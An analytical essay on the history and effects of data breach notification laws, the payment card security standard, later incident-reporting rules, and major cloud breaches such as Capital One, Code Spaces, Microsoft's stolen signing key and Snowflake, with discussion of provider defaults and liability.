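The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) applied to state agencies and to anyone doing business in California who held computerized personal information. They had to notify a California resident if an unauthorized person had acquired that resident's unencrypted information, or if they reasonably believed one had. Personal information meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it. The notice had to go out "without unreasonable delay", though the police could ask for more time. Customers could sue a business if its failure to comply injured them.

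Business groups had lobbied for a narrower law. An earlier draft covered any information that an intruder "may have" accessed. The Investment Company Institute, the mutual fund industry's trade association, complained in *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002) that this would alarm people for no reason. It also estimated that one company would have to spend about $5 million on postage to notify its 15 million shareholders. The final law addressed most of the complaint about postage by letting an organization use email, its website and statewide media instead if individual notices would cost over $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people.

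Legislators did not fix another problem the institute had raised. An organization had to report only the breaches it discovered, so one that never looked for intruders would have little to report. Skinner made the same criticism but thought courts might still hold careless organizations liable under contract or negligence law. Good records could spare an organization from sending notices by showing that an intruder had not reached any personal information.

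The exemption for encrypted data was a concession to industry. The rationale was sensible, since a thief can do little with well-encrypted records and a notice would mostly cause worry. *Encryption Safe Harbours* adds that such exemptions are meant to encourage organizations to encrypt what they store. But SB 1386 did not define encryption, set a minimum strength, or cover cases where the thief also took the key.

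The law did not require firewalls, patches or any other security measure. Simitian wanted a narrow bill that could pass, and its main purpose was to tell people about breaches so that they could protect themselves. Simitian also expected "shame and cost" to push organizations to improve their security. The legislature therefore did not have to choose one technical standard for banks, universities and small shops.

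It also meant that the law was a poor match for the break-in that got it passed. If SB 1386 had been in force in April 2002, the server would have been just as exposed, and the employees might not have heard any sooner. Nobody knew of the intrusion for the first month, and for the next two weeks the data center was under instructions from a police task force not to report it. The law would have allowed that delay.

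### ChoicePoint and the spread to other states

For more than a year and a half, no other state had such a law in force. Then in February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians, as SB 1386 required, that criminals had obtained their records. After attorneys general in other states protested, ChoicePoint sent letters across the country, and it eventually acknowledged that the breach had affected more than 163,000 people.

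The criminals had opened accounts as customers, so they did not need to break into anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that ChoicePoint had approved applicants who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. It also alleged that the company had failed to tighten its checks after law enforcement subpoenas alerted it to fraud dating back to 2001.

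In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. It also had to verify its customers' identities, set up a security program and pay for an independent audit every two years for twenty years. California's law had exposed the breach, but the FTC brought its case under older laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and its own general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

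ChoicePoint's revenue still rose 15% in 2005, to a record $1.1 billion (Insurance Journal, 2006), so the settlement cost it about 1.4% of one year's revenue. Public shame was unlikely to hurt the company much, because its customers were businesses. The people whose records it sold were not its customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

State legislators reacted much more strongly. A preprint of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) lists when these laws took effect. Eight states followed California in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 more by the end of 2009. All fifty had a law by 2018.

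The timing suggests that the ChoicePoint breach did more than the payroll break-in to spread the rule. Other states could have copied California's text as early as September 2002, but most waited until a breach had affected their own residents. The rule would probably have spread without ChoicePoint. Several other companies disclosed large breaches in 2005, so another case would likely have had the same effect within months. States also routinely copy one another, and Romanosky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a policy becomes harder to resist as more states adopt it.

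SB 1386 had made such cases more likely to become public, because it forced companies to disclose thefts that only they knew about. Those thefts could then become what Birkland calls focusing events. National companies also found it awkward to notify only their Californian customers.

State breach notification laws were not identical. According to Consumer Reports' *Notice of Security Breach State Laws* (2007), Arizona excused an organization from giving notice if a reasonable investigation found no reasonable likelihood of harm. Maximum civil penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida. Proposals for a single federal law failed in 2011 and 2014, so a company with customers nationwide still has to follow the law of each customer's state.

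### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They grouped complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 into six-month periods, which gave 800 observations. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one. They adjusted for population, income, unemployment and related laws, and used complaints about other kinds of fraud to account for identity theft unrelated to breaches.

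*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) gives a simple example of this kind of comparison. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a notification law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. If Colorado had followed New Mexico's trend, its rate would have reached 97, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 8 reports per 100,000, or about 8%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Using many states and periods makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual state.

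The comparison would also be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was already unusually high. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner or pass them faster.

The 6.1% figure is still hard to interpret. The complaints did not show which thefts came from breaches, so the researchers could measure only the total. One survey they cite traced about 35% of identity fraud to information that businesses controlled. If the laws reduced all identity theft by 6%, they must have reduced that part by about 17%, which seems a large effect for notification letters. If the 6% applies only to that part, the total fell by about 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

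The result was not stable either. Cate points out in *Information Security Breaches* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon, where Romanosky's team worked, had found no statistically significant effect in 2008. At the time, they had fewer years of data and many of the laws were new.

Kesari used data up to 2020 and a different method. For each state that adopted a rule, the method builds an artificial comparison state, a weighted average of states without the rule that followed a similar path beforehand. Kesari also separated the laws into their parts:

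| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice of stolen encrypted data if the thief could also get the key | −11.5% |
| No exception for breaches unlikely to cause harm | +4.9% |

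The estimate for the basic duty is close to Romanosky's, but results varied a lot between states. Reports increased in some after they passed a law, and Kesari says elsewhere that there is little evidence the basic duty made a difference. The stronger results for regulators are plausible, since an attorney general can investigate a company and an individual customer generally can't.

As Kesari acknowledges, Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found that breach notification laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. The finding on identity theft is harder to dismiss than the one on breaches, which is weak evidence because a law that forces companies to report breaches will raise the number reported even if security improves. Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff agreed with Kesari about the benefits of telling regulators, but found that deadlines and rules on encrypted data were associated with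 more identity theft, the opposite of Kesari's result.

All these studies share two problems. Many victims never file a report, and a company that responds to California's law by notifying everyone also protects people in states with no law. The second problem would make the laws look less effective than they were. The evidence is probably good enough to rule out a large reduction in identity theft, but not to show a small one.

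### Unread letters and the cost of notice

A breach notice can prevent fraud only if the recipient understands it and acts on it, for example by freezing a credit file so that a thief cannot open new accounts. A Berkeley law clinic's survey found that about 28% of people who received a breach letter did not understand the possible consequences after reading it. The figure appears in an announcement, on file with Santa Clara County, about a 2011 change to California's law that also required organizations to send the attorney general a copy of any notice going to more than 500 Californians. Still, 62% of respondents in a 2016 RAND Corporation survey said they had accepted free credit monitoring after a breach.

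Critics also argue that frequent warnings about harmless breaches teach people to ignore the serious ones. Kesari's result for states without an exception for low-risk breaches fits this argument, but the notices may instead have prompted more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway. Cate notes that the GAO found evidence of true identity theft in only one of the 24 largest breaches reported between January 2000 and June 2005.

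Simitian also hoped that embarrassment would lead to better security. *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a study in which corporate security chiefs said the laws had "empowered them to implement new access controls, auditing measures, and encryption". The study was not entirely independent, because it came from the Berkeley clinic that Mulligan had joined before suggesting the notice provision, and it relied on what the security chiefs said about their own work. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* (Winn, 2009) cites a survey in which the share of organizations with an encryption strategy rose from 16% to 21% in about two years. The laws may have helped, but the rise was small and the survey cannot separate their effect from other reasons to encrypt.

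The direct cost of notices seems modest. Kesari values the basic duty's effect at $102 million a year, based on nearly 15,000 fewer identity theft reports at $6,900 each. Most of the $6,900 is the victim's time. According to the announcement in the Santa Clara County file, at least 500 million records had been compromised since 2005, or about 75 million a year. Sending a letter for each record at the 37 cents the mutual fund association assumed would have cost about $28 million a year. That figure leaves out lawyers, call centers and the time people spend reading the letters, so the comparison is only rough.

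If Kesari's estimate is right, the basic laws were probably worth having. If the studies that found no effect are right, the case for the laws depends on people's right to know what happened to their data and on the information regulators get. Either way, most of the burden falls on organizations that have lost control of someone's data, which is easier to defend than a burden on everyone.

### The payment card standard

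The credit card companies took a more direct approach by setting security rules for businesses that handled card data. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programs into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It required these businesses to maintain a firewall, replace default passwords, install patches, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and test their defenses regularly. If California's data center had followed similar rules, the 2002 break-in would probably have failed.

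No single incident explains the standard. Skinner lists the theft of eight million card numbers from a Nebraska data processor in February 2003, which may have added to the pressure, but Visa had started its own program in 2001. The card companies also had a lasting financial motive, because banks and merchants usually bear the cost of card fraud.

Card companies enforce the standard through contracts. A card company can penalize the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank can pass the penalty on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop loses the ability to accept cards. Large merchants need an outside assessor or a trained internal one, while most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

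A contract has some advantages over a statute. The card companies can update technical rules without waiting for fifty legislatures, as they did with a major revision in 2022, and most shops have more to fear from losing the ability to take cards than from a $10,000 fine. But the standard protects card numbers, not Social Security numbers or medical records, and cardholders have no say in it. Assessments are also generally confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the standard works.

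A company can pass a security assessment and still be breached. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and about two months later criminals began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. The certificate showed at most that Target met the standard at the time of the assessment.

Laws and private industry rules can be combined. In 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the card industry's security standard. This made the standard legally binding, but it also let an industry body change what Nevada's law required.

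### Reporting to governments and investors

Later rules put more emphasis on telling authorities, and they set much shorter deadlines:

| Rule | Who must hear about the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws | The people affected and, in many states, a regulator | Often "without unreasonable delay"; where there is a fixed limit, commonly 45 to 90 days |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018 | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority, where feasible; "without undue delay" for individuals |
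| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours after the organization reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment |

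California has also tightened its own law. Since January 2026 organizations have generally had 30 days to notify residents.

The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach runs from when an organization becomes aware of it, so there is no deadline for detecting one, as under SB 1386. But the GDPR also requires security measures appropriate to the risk, which SB 1386 does not, and this makes it riskier for an organization to avoid finding out about breaches. An organization need not tell the authority about a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, which suggests it thought authorities were receiving too many reports of minor ones.

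The SEC's rule protects investors rather than the people whose data is stolen. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a theft that is disastrous for a few thousand people might not be material at a very large company. The four days begin only when the company decides the incident is material, though the rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. In May 2025 several banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the requirement, arguing among other things that early publicity could help attackers. The mutual fund association had used much the same argument against SB 1386.

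Congress passed the critical infrastructure law the year after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. Kesari describes it as mainly a national security law. The reports it requires go to CISA, which can warn other possible targets, so a 72-hour deadline makes more sense than it would for letters to customers.

The duty to report under this law begins only when a final regulation takes effect. CISA proposed one in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organizations, and businesses objected that it was too broad and overlapped with other reporting rules. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline Congress had set and moved its target to May 2026, five years after the pipeline attack.

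## Cloud breaches and who is responsible for security

Breach notification laws apply mainly to the organization that collected the data. When California passed the first one, that organization usually ran the computers as well. Cloud computing separated the two roles, because a cloud provider owns large data centers and rents out storage, servers and databases over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began doing this in 2006, and Microsoft and Google later became its main competitors.

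Cloud customers cannot inspect the building, the hardware or the software that keeps their servers apart from other customers', so they have to trust the provider to protect all three. They do control many settings, which they can change from anywhere in the world. This is convenient, but it makes some mistakes much more damaging. A customer can make millions of records public by changing one setting, and someone who steals the right password can delete all of a company's servers remotely.

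### How providers divide the work

Cloud providers divide security duties between themselves and their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The division depends on what the customer rents. Suppose a shop rents a server from Amazon for its website and keeps its invoices in S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* would assign the duties like this:

| Layer | Rented server | Storage service |
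|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and network | Amazon | Amazon |
| Software that separates customers from one another | Amazon | Amazon |
| Operating system and its patches | Shop | Amazon |
| Website software | Shop | Does not apply |
| Rules on who may connect or read files | Shop | Shop |
| The data, including encryption options | Shop | Shop |

When a shop runs its server in Amazon's cloud, Amazon is responsible for preventing the theft of disks from the data center. The shop is responsible for patching the server and making sure its invoices aren't publicly readable online.

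The division of responsibility works well for patches, because it is clear who must install each one. It works less well for settings, because the customer chooses them but the provider decides which ones exist, how clearly to describe them, and what the defaults are. Much of the argument about cloud breaches is about how much blame a provider deserves for these decisions.

### Code Spaces

Code Spaces stored programmers' source code and ran its business on Amazon's cloud. On 17 June 2014 attackers flooded its site with traffic, which happened quite often. This time someone had also got into the control panel of its Amazon account and left messages that led to a demand for a large payment. The blog post *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) preserves the closing notice in which the company described what happened next.

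Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting things at random. The attack lasted about 12 hours. By the end, the company had lost most of its data, machine configurations and backups, including what it called its "offsite backups". It could not afford to recover and refund its customers, so it closed.

The intruder apparently never got into Code Spaces' servers, which required private keys. Access to the control panel was enough, because the company's data and backups could both be reached from it. In an older kind of company, with backup tapes in a vault across town, someone who took over the servers could not also have erased the tapes.

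Under shared responsibility, this was the customer's failure, and a backup with another provider would probably have saved the company. Amazon had offered multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, since 2009, but did not begin requiring it for the most powerful logins until 2024. The company did not explain how the intruder got in or whether it used multi-factor login.

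### The open storage of 2017

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, so a bucket became public only if a customer made it public. In 2017 security researchers searched for public buckets and found many that should have been private. Deep Root Analytics, a contractor to the Republican Party, had exposed records on about 198 million American voters. NICE Systems, a contractor to the telephone company Verizon, had exposed the details of millions of Verizon's customers.

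Some of the settings were easy to misunderstand. One opened a bucket to "authenticated users", which sounds like a company's own staff but meant anyone with an Amazon account. The publisher Dow Jones exposed data on at least 2.2 million customers this way.

Amazon responded with warnings in November 2017. It added tools for checking permissions, put a banner on the main S3 screen to identify public buckets and moved those buckets to the top of the list. According to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, "none of this seemed to work". A year later, Fleishman (2018) wrote in *Amazon Announces a Security Change That May Help Companies Using AWS* that customers still "routinely leave private files available for public consumption".

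In November 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that let an administrator close every current and future bucket in an account to the public, whatever permissions individual buckets had (AWS, 2018). This addressed the cause much better than a banner did, but administrators of existing accounts still had to find the setting and turn it on.

### How the Capital One intruder got in

In July 2019 the bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications. The data was in S3 buckets that were not public, and the intruder reached them through Amazon's metadata service.

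A program on a rented server often needs to read files in the customer's storage, which requires credentials. Programmers used to write passwords into their code, where other people could find them. The metadata service instead gives the program temporary credentials on request, through an internal address that only software on the same server can reach.

The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025) and Amazon's letters to Congress describe the main steps:

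1. Thompson used a script to scan millions of internet addresses belonging to AWS for vulnerable systems.
2. Capital One's web firewall, which was supposed to filter out harmful requests, had a configuration error. It passed Thompson's request on to the metadata service.
3. The metadata service treated the request as coming from the firewall's own server and returned credentials.
4. Capital One had given those credentials wider permissions than it probably intended, so Thompson could use them to download customers' files.

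Getting a server to make a request on the attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF. Encryption did not protect the files, because the stolen access also let Thompson decrypt them. Capital One had separately replaced most Social Security numbers with codes, which kept those numbers secret, but about 140,000 lacked this protection.

The bank did not notice the theft for months. It found out only after Thompson sent messages about it to Kat Valentine, a security professional, who reported it.

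### The intruder and the bank

According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson took credentials from at least 200 organizations and data from at least 30, including Capital One. She also used her victims' accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which left them with the bills. A jury convicted her in June 2022 of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended 14 to 17½ years in prison. Judge Robert Lasnik instead sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation.

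In March 2025 the appeals court voted two to one to throw out that sentence as unreasonably lenient. Thompson had suggested that her crimes had done some good because the companies improved their security. The judges replied that she could have pointed out the flaws without stealing anything, much as Cornell's investigators had reasoned about Morris. Lasnik imposed essentially the same sentence again that November, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, and kept an order to repay $40.7 million. Thompson will probably never be able to pay most of it.

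Capital One's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that around 2015 the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. It also found that the bank's internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and that its directors did not hold managers to account for some of the problems the auditors did raise. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the fine as the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach.

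The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle its customers' lawsuits. According to ORX News, the bank also reported spending over $100 million on cleaning up. With its $80 million regulatory fine, the total comes to at least $370 million before insurance, or about 1.3% of the bank's 2019 revenue of $28.6 billion. ChoicePoint's settlement had cost that company a similar share of its revenue.

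### Amazon's part in the breach

In October 2019 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Amazon. They argued in their letter, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that its cloud was vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF). Google had built in mandatory protection against the attack in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and a researcher had publicly demonstrated it in 2014. According to CIO Dive, another researcher reported the problem to Amazon in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those its competitors had taken.

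An Amazon spokesperson called the letter "baseless". Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". Capital One had misconfigured its own firewall and granted overly broad permissions, and Schmidt argued that an intruder with that much access could have reached the data in other ways. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but never announced a case against Amazon over the breach.

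Schmidt was right that both mistakes were the bank's, but the metadata service seems important too, because it let an attacker use a badly configured firewall to get working credentials. Schmidt also wrote that Amazon knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF attacks on its customers, but the scale of Thompson's thefts suggests that Amazon was not well placed to know. If 200 customers leave their credentials within reach of one script, the design probably deserves some of the blame along with the customers.

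### What Amazon changed

Less than a month after the senators' letter, Amazon released a second version of the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how it works. A program must first ask for a secret token and then show the token with every request for credentials. Three features make it hard for an outsider to get one:

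- The program has to ask with a type of web request called PUT, which misconfigured firewalls very rarely pass on.
- The service refuses anyone whose request carries the label that relaying servers normally add to show who the original sender was.
- By default, the reply can make only one hop across a network, so it expires before it can leave the server.

The new version of the metadata service would very probably have stopped Thompson at the third step. PortSwigger's *'Belt and suspenders' protections added to metadata services* also linked the new version to the Capital One breach at the time. Amazon still said the old version was "fully secure" and left both versions on by default.

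The breach probably sped up the change, but the idea did not come from it. Two competitors had introduced similar protection without suffering a famous breach of this kind, so Amazon would probably have followed them eventually. Amazon may also have started work on the change before the breach became public.

Amazon took much longer to change what happened to customers who did nothing:

| Protection | First offered | Safer default |
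|---|---|---|
| Block on public storage | November 2018 | April 2023, for all new buckets |
| New metadata service | November 2019 | Announced by November 2023, for new types of server |

AWS's *Heads-Up*, which announced the storage change, noted that the block was already the default for buckets created through the web page. The 2023 change extended that default to buckets created by programs, and it applied in every region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023). InfoQ (2023) reported that customers could still turn the old version of the metadata service back on.

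Amazon had good reason to be careful, because customers had written a lot of software for the old metadata service, and removing the service overnight would have broken some of that software. Four years still seems too long, especially for new servers, which ran old software only if a customer installed it.

### Why a default reaches more customers than advice does

To follow security advice, a customer has to hear about it, see that it matters to them, find the time, and be confident that the change will not break anything. If 80% of customers get past each step, only about 41% make the change. A safer default also protects customers who never heard the advice.

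*State of Cloud Security* (2024), a study of thousands of organizations by the monitoring company Datadog, found that only 32% of Amazon servers required the new metadata service nearly five years after its release. The share was 42% among servers less than two weeks old and 10% among those more than a year old. By then, Amazon had made the new service standard in a popular version of its operating system.

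Fear of breaking things explains only part of the delay. According to Datadog, 70% of servers had used only the new version for two weeks. The owners of at least 38% of all servers could therefore probably have switched off the old version without any effect, but had not.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, provides better evidence. Microsoft began blocking public access to new storage accounts by default in November 2023. The share of Azure storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. On Amazon's cloud, the share of public buckets barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%, although the share of buckets with public access blocked rose from 73% to 79%. Some of the remaining public buckets are public on purpose, because websites use them to serve images and other files.

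An unsafe default is just as persistent. Azure's AI services come with permanent access keys already created, which are useful to a thief because they do not expire. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organizations using these services left the keys in place, while only 17% of those using Amazon's equivalent service used such keys. The figures are not perfectly comparable, since some Azure customers may never use their keys, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

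All of this evidence comes from Datadog's own customers, who pay for monitoring and are probably more careful than average. Newer servers may also belong to better-run teams. A new default usually doesn't change what a customer has already built. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reported in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that use of the storage block was leveling off and that Amazon's 2023 default did not cover older buckets.

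### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. No setting available to these customers could have kept the hackers out.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user. It signs each token with a secret key so that its servers can recognize genuine ones. The hackers had somehow obtained a key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens for any account they wanted. The key was for personal accounts and should not have worked for government email, but the email service did not check which kind of key had signed a token.

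The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Many other customers didn't have these logs. After criticism from officials and security experts, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to include more logs at no extra cost.

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. The Biden administration had created it in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board studies air crashes. Its members came from government and private companies. It could not issue fines or force anyone to give evidence.

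In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had replaced these signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had caused a large outage, and it had no system to warn staff that an old key still worked. The board found that other large providers had protections Microsoft lacked. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving a mistaken explanation on its website. In September 2023 the company had suggested that the key leaked through a crash file, but it had no evidence of a file containing the key and did not correct the statement until March 2024. Nobody has publicly established how the hackers got the key.

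Microsoft accepted the board's findings. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Bill Gates had given nearly the same instruction in 2002. The company tied part of senior executives' pay to security and moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware and systems. The board's report was only one cause of these changes. Microsoft had already announced a security program in November 2023, and in January 2024 it found Russian hackers in its executives' email.

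In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Critics had reasonable complaints about the board, including that some members worked for competitors of the companies it might examine. But its Microsoft report gave the company's other customers an account of the failure that Microsoft had not, which was a good argument for reforming the board rather than ending its work.

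### Snowflake and mandatory multi-factor login

In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes data in the cloud. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm that helped investigate, notified about 165 organizations that they might have been affected. The criminals stole AT&T's records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts over six months of 2022.

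Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Malware on other computers had stolen the passwords, some as early as 2020, and customers had not changed them. The affected accounts did not use multi-factor login. Under the shared responsibility model, these were all the customers' failures.

However, Snowflake had let each user decide whether to turn on multi-factor login, and had given administrators no simple way to require it of everyone. It added a way to do so in July 2024, about a month after the thefts became widely known. That autumn it made multi-factor login the default for people using passwords in new accounts. It then announced that it would end password-only logins in stages, which eventually ran into 2026.

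The three largest cloud providers were also moving toward mandatory multi-factor login. Amazon and Microsoft began requiring it for some users in 2024, and Google announced a similar plan that November. Amazon had announced its requirement in 2023, before the Snowflake thefts, so the thefts cannot explain the whole trend, though they more plausibly explain why Snowflake moved so quickly.

### European supervision

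Most of these changes were vendor practices, which a company can reverse. The European Union has gone further for providers that serve banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. That November, the three European financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so 2026 is the first full year of direct oversight.

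Each critical provider has one of the supervisors as its lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a provider refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. The overseer cannot charge a provider for ignoring a recommendation, but it can publicize the refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the service.

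DORA leaves financial firms fully responsible for their own compliance, so a European bank that repeated Capital One's mistakes would still be at fault. But under DORA, a supervisor could also examine the cloud provider's default settings and recommend safer ones.

The same three supervisors had asked for oversight of critical providers in April 2019, three months before Capital One disclosed the theft, so the breach did not inspire this arrangement. It is too early to tell how well the oversight works. Since 1962, American bank regulators have been able to examine companies that serve banks, but the orders they issued over the breach in 2020 were against Capital One and its subsidiaries, not Amazon.

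### Whether the costs fell on those who could fix the cause

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, the penalty on Capital One was justified, because the bank could have limited its firewall's permissions at little cost and nobody else knew what the firewall needed to do. But Amazon paid no penalty, so it had no direct reason from the case to protect its other customers. It could fix the metadata service for all of them at once, and its competitors had shown that this was practical.

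A serious argument against making providers pay for their customers' mistakes is that prices would rise for careful customers, and careless ones would have less reason to improve. Providers also cannot always recognize a mistake. Schmidt told Wyden that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control", according to CIO Dive. This is a good reason not to blame Amazon for every open bucket, but a weaker defense of an unsafe default. A provider can start with the safer setting without knowing what each customer intends, since a customer who wants something else can change it.

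Microsoft is the clearest case of a provider that escaped most of the consequences of a breach. Only Microsoft could have replaced the old key or corrected the check on tokens, but its customers had their email stolen. The board's report correctly blamed Microsoft and led to more specific improvements than a fine alone would have, though it depended on a board that the government could dismiss in a day.

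The people whose data was stolen had not chosen the cloud provider or the settings. Capital One's settlement came to less than $2 for each person affected. AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $28 million over the Snowflake theft, or about 25 cents for each affected customer.

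## Whether incidents slowed adoption

Usage figures give little support to the common belief that one bad early incident can frighten users away from a new computing technology for good, though the figures can hide smaller effects. Capital One, for example, closed the last of its own data centers in 2020, the year after the theft, and ran everything in the cloud from then on.

### Use before and after

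| Incident | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Internet hosts | 56,000 (October 1988) | 159,000 (October 1989) | +184% |
| Attacks on large websites, February 2000 | US online retail sales | $4.5 billion (last quarter of 1999) | $7.7 billion (last quarter of 2000) | +72% |
| Capital One breach, disclosed July 2019 | Amazon's cloud revenue | $25.7 billion (2018) | $45.4 billion (2020) | +77% |

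GAO put the number of internet hosts, the computers attached to the network, at about 20,000 in early 1987 and over 60,000 in early 1989, a few months after the worm. The more detailed figures in the table come from *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) and are based on host names that a program collected from the internet's directory of domains. The number of hosts multiplied by 2.8 in the year after the worm, which was faster than the rate in the ten months before it, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.3 in a year.

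The program could not collect complete data until around 1988, so some of the early growth may only reflect better counting. Growth then slowed, with the number of hosts roughly doubling in each of the next two years. The worm is unlikely to have caused the slowdown if it had no visible effect in the first year.

Universities also had strong reasons to stay on the internet. GAO reported that researchers on government-sponsored projects could generally use it for free, and about 290 campus networks had joined the National Science Foundation's network by September 1988. In early 1989, a few months after the worm, the foundation invited bids to build and run a faster network.

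Amazon's cloud revenue grew 47% in 2018, 37% in 2019 and 30% in 2020, according to its financial reports. This slowdown began before Capital One disclosed its breach. Year-over-year growth in quarterly revenue had already fallen from 49% to 37% in the year before the disclosure. There is also no clear sign that customers moved to Microsoft, whose cloud growth fell from 64% to 59% in the quarter of the disclosure.

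The breach could still have cost Amazon some business. If its revenue would otherwise have grown 33% in 2020, the loss was about $1 billion that year, too small to see in the total. The pandemic makes such a small difference even harder to detect because it pushed many companies online that year.

### The attacks of February 2000

On 7 February 2000, a teenager who called himself Mafiaboy made Yahoo unreachable for about three hours with a denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so much fake traffic that real visitors cannot get through. Over the next two days he did the same to Amazon, Buy.com, CNN, eBay, E\*Trade and ZDNet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wake-up week for Web security* found little damage beyond an hour or two of lost sales.

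The sales missed during the attack may only have been delayed. On a security mailing list, Ryan Russell asked what Amazon would have lost if it had sold $800,000 of goods on the day of the attack, instead of the usual $1 million, and then $1.2 million the next day. But Bellovin (2000), in *Re: Recent Attacks*, pointed to E\*Trade, a stockbroker whose customers cared a lot about timing. Someone who has to wait to sell a falling share may get a lower price.

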